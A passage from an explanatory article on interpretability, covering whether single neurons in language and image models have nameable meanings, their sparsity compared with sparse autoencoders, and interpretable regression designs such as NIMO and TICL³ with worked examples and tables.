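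Single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. So a direction that is good for steering a model may not be the best one for prediction.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Switching off one neuron may do nothing, even if the model normally uses it, because others supply the same information.

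### Whether single neurons have nameable meanings

If each neuron had a clear meaning, researchers could use neurons as regression features without training an autoencoder. For years, the standard view was that most neurons have no clear meaning. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Its example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

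*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. When the network had later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

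Shone and Dunlap reach a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the inputs that activate it, but its output has one meaning. An automated description of those inputs does not mention John.

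The distinction matters for regression because a coefficient multiplies the neuron's activation, not its output. A probe for hacking-related text that gave this neuron a large coefficient could also flag Bible commentaries. A neuron's name is most useful for interpreting a probe if it describes everything that activates the neuron.

A model written in terms of neurons would be long even if every neuron were perfectly named. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In the language model they tested, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 2.9%. Even after this reduction, the model still used hundreds of neurons per layer for every token.

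inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are sparser in proportion, yet a full account of one prediction gets longer.

Sparse autoencoders have no clear advantage on this point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. All this work concerns models that outsiders can inspect. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to those labs' unpublished architectures.

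### NIMO: one coefficient per feature and a network for corrections

Some designs leave the original features in place and use a network to adjust their coefficients. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, use the equation

ŷ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ))

where x₋ⱼ stands for all the features except xⱼ, and gⱼ is a correction computed by a neural network. The features are standardised, so their averages are zero, and the design forces every correction to be zero when the other features are at their averages. For a case like that, one more unit of xⱼ changes the prediction by exactly βⱼ.

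For other cases the effect can be very different. Xu and colleagues test the model on artificial data from this equation, plus a little noise:

y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁)) + 0·x₃

NIMO recovers coefficients close to the true 3, −3 and 0. But the effect of x₁ depends heavily on x₂. With x₁ at its average, the true slopes are:

| x₂, in standard deviations from its average | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
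|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of x₁ after correction | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Actual slope of y in x₁ | −3 | 3 | 9 |

Half a standard deviation is enough to reverse the sign. Even the corrected coefficient differs from the actual slope, because the correction for x₂ also depends on x₁. Working out what happens when x₁ changes for one person requires the whole network.

Xu and colleagues argue that the separate linear part keeps the coefficients stable and identifiable. This seems right when plenty of cases are near the average on every feature, but it can fail otherwise, as it does for exclusive-or with both features coded as −1 and 1. NIMO can fit exclusive-or perfectly using only the term for x₁, with a coefficient of 0.5 that the network multiplies by −1 when x₂ is 1 and by 1 when x₂ is −1. A coefficient of −0.5 with the opposite multipliers gives the same predictions. Because no case has x₂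 = 0, the data alone cannot determine even the coefficient's sign.

This problem is more common in high dimensions. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, a typical case is about ten standard deviations from the point where every feature is average, and practically no case is within five. The coefficients then describe an imaginary case far from the real ones, and their values depend on how smoothly the network extrapolates to that point.

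### A separate linear model for each case

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, present a method called TICL³ that produces new coefficients for every prediction. It relies on the tabular foundation model TabICLv2 and works as follows:

1. TabICLv2 computes class probabilities and an internal representation for every training example, without access to that example's own label.
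2. A shared linear model, with a mixture of lasso and ridge penalties, learns to predict those probabilities from the features.
3. For a new case, the method finds the training examples with the most similar representations.
4. A second linear model learns the errors that the shared model makes on those neighbours.
5. The method adds the two sets of coefficients and uses the sum to score the new case.

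Suppose a loan applicant's debt is two standard deviations above average. If the shared coefficient for debt is 0.10 and the local correction is −0.04, debt adds 2 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.12 to the applicant's default score. All the features' contributions, plus a baseline, add up exactly to the score. The method then limits scores to between 0 and 1 and rescales them into probabilities.

Across 386 evaluations on classification data, TICL³ beat CatBoost in 266 and was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, a small loss for an exact list of contributions. However, if the applicant paid off some debt, their representation would change, the method might pick different neighbours, and every coefficient could change. The applicant therefore cannot use the 0.06 to work out how much lower their score would be, as they could with a coefficient in an ordinary linear regression. Eisenberg and colleagues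 note that the contributions do not explain how the features affect the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients.

Both linear models are also fit to TabICLv2's probabilities instead of the actual outcomes, so their coefficients will tend to reproduce any mistake TabICLv2 makes about a group of applicants.

| Linear model | What a coefficient gives | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| On features written as code | The effect of a feature that anyone can compute | How the language model arrived at the feature |
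| Probe on raw activations | The effect of one activation on the probe's score | What the activation means and whether the network uses it |
| On sparse autoencoder features | The effect of a learned feature on the class score | How the network computes the feature, and the cases its name misses |
| NIMO | The effect of a feature when all the others are average | The correction for every other case |
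| TICL³ | The feature's weight in the score for one case | Why this case got these neighbours and coefficients |

Another option is to put the readable weights on training examples. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of known outcomes, with more weight on examples that a foundation model represents as similar. On 55 datasets, it was about as accurate as existing tabular foundation models. A doctor could look up the past patients given the most weight in a prediction and judge whether they resemble the new patient. But no feature gets a coefficient, and the network used to measure similarity is still a black box.
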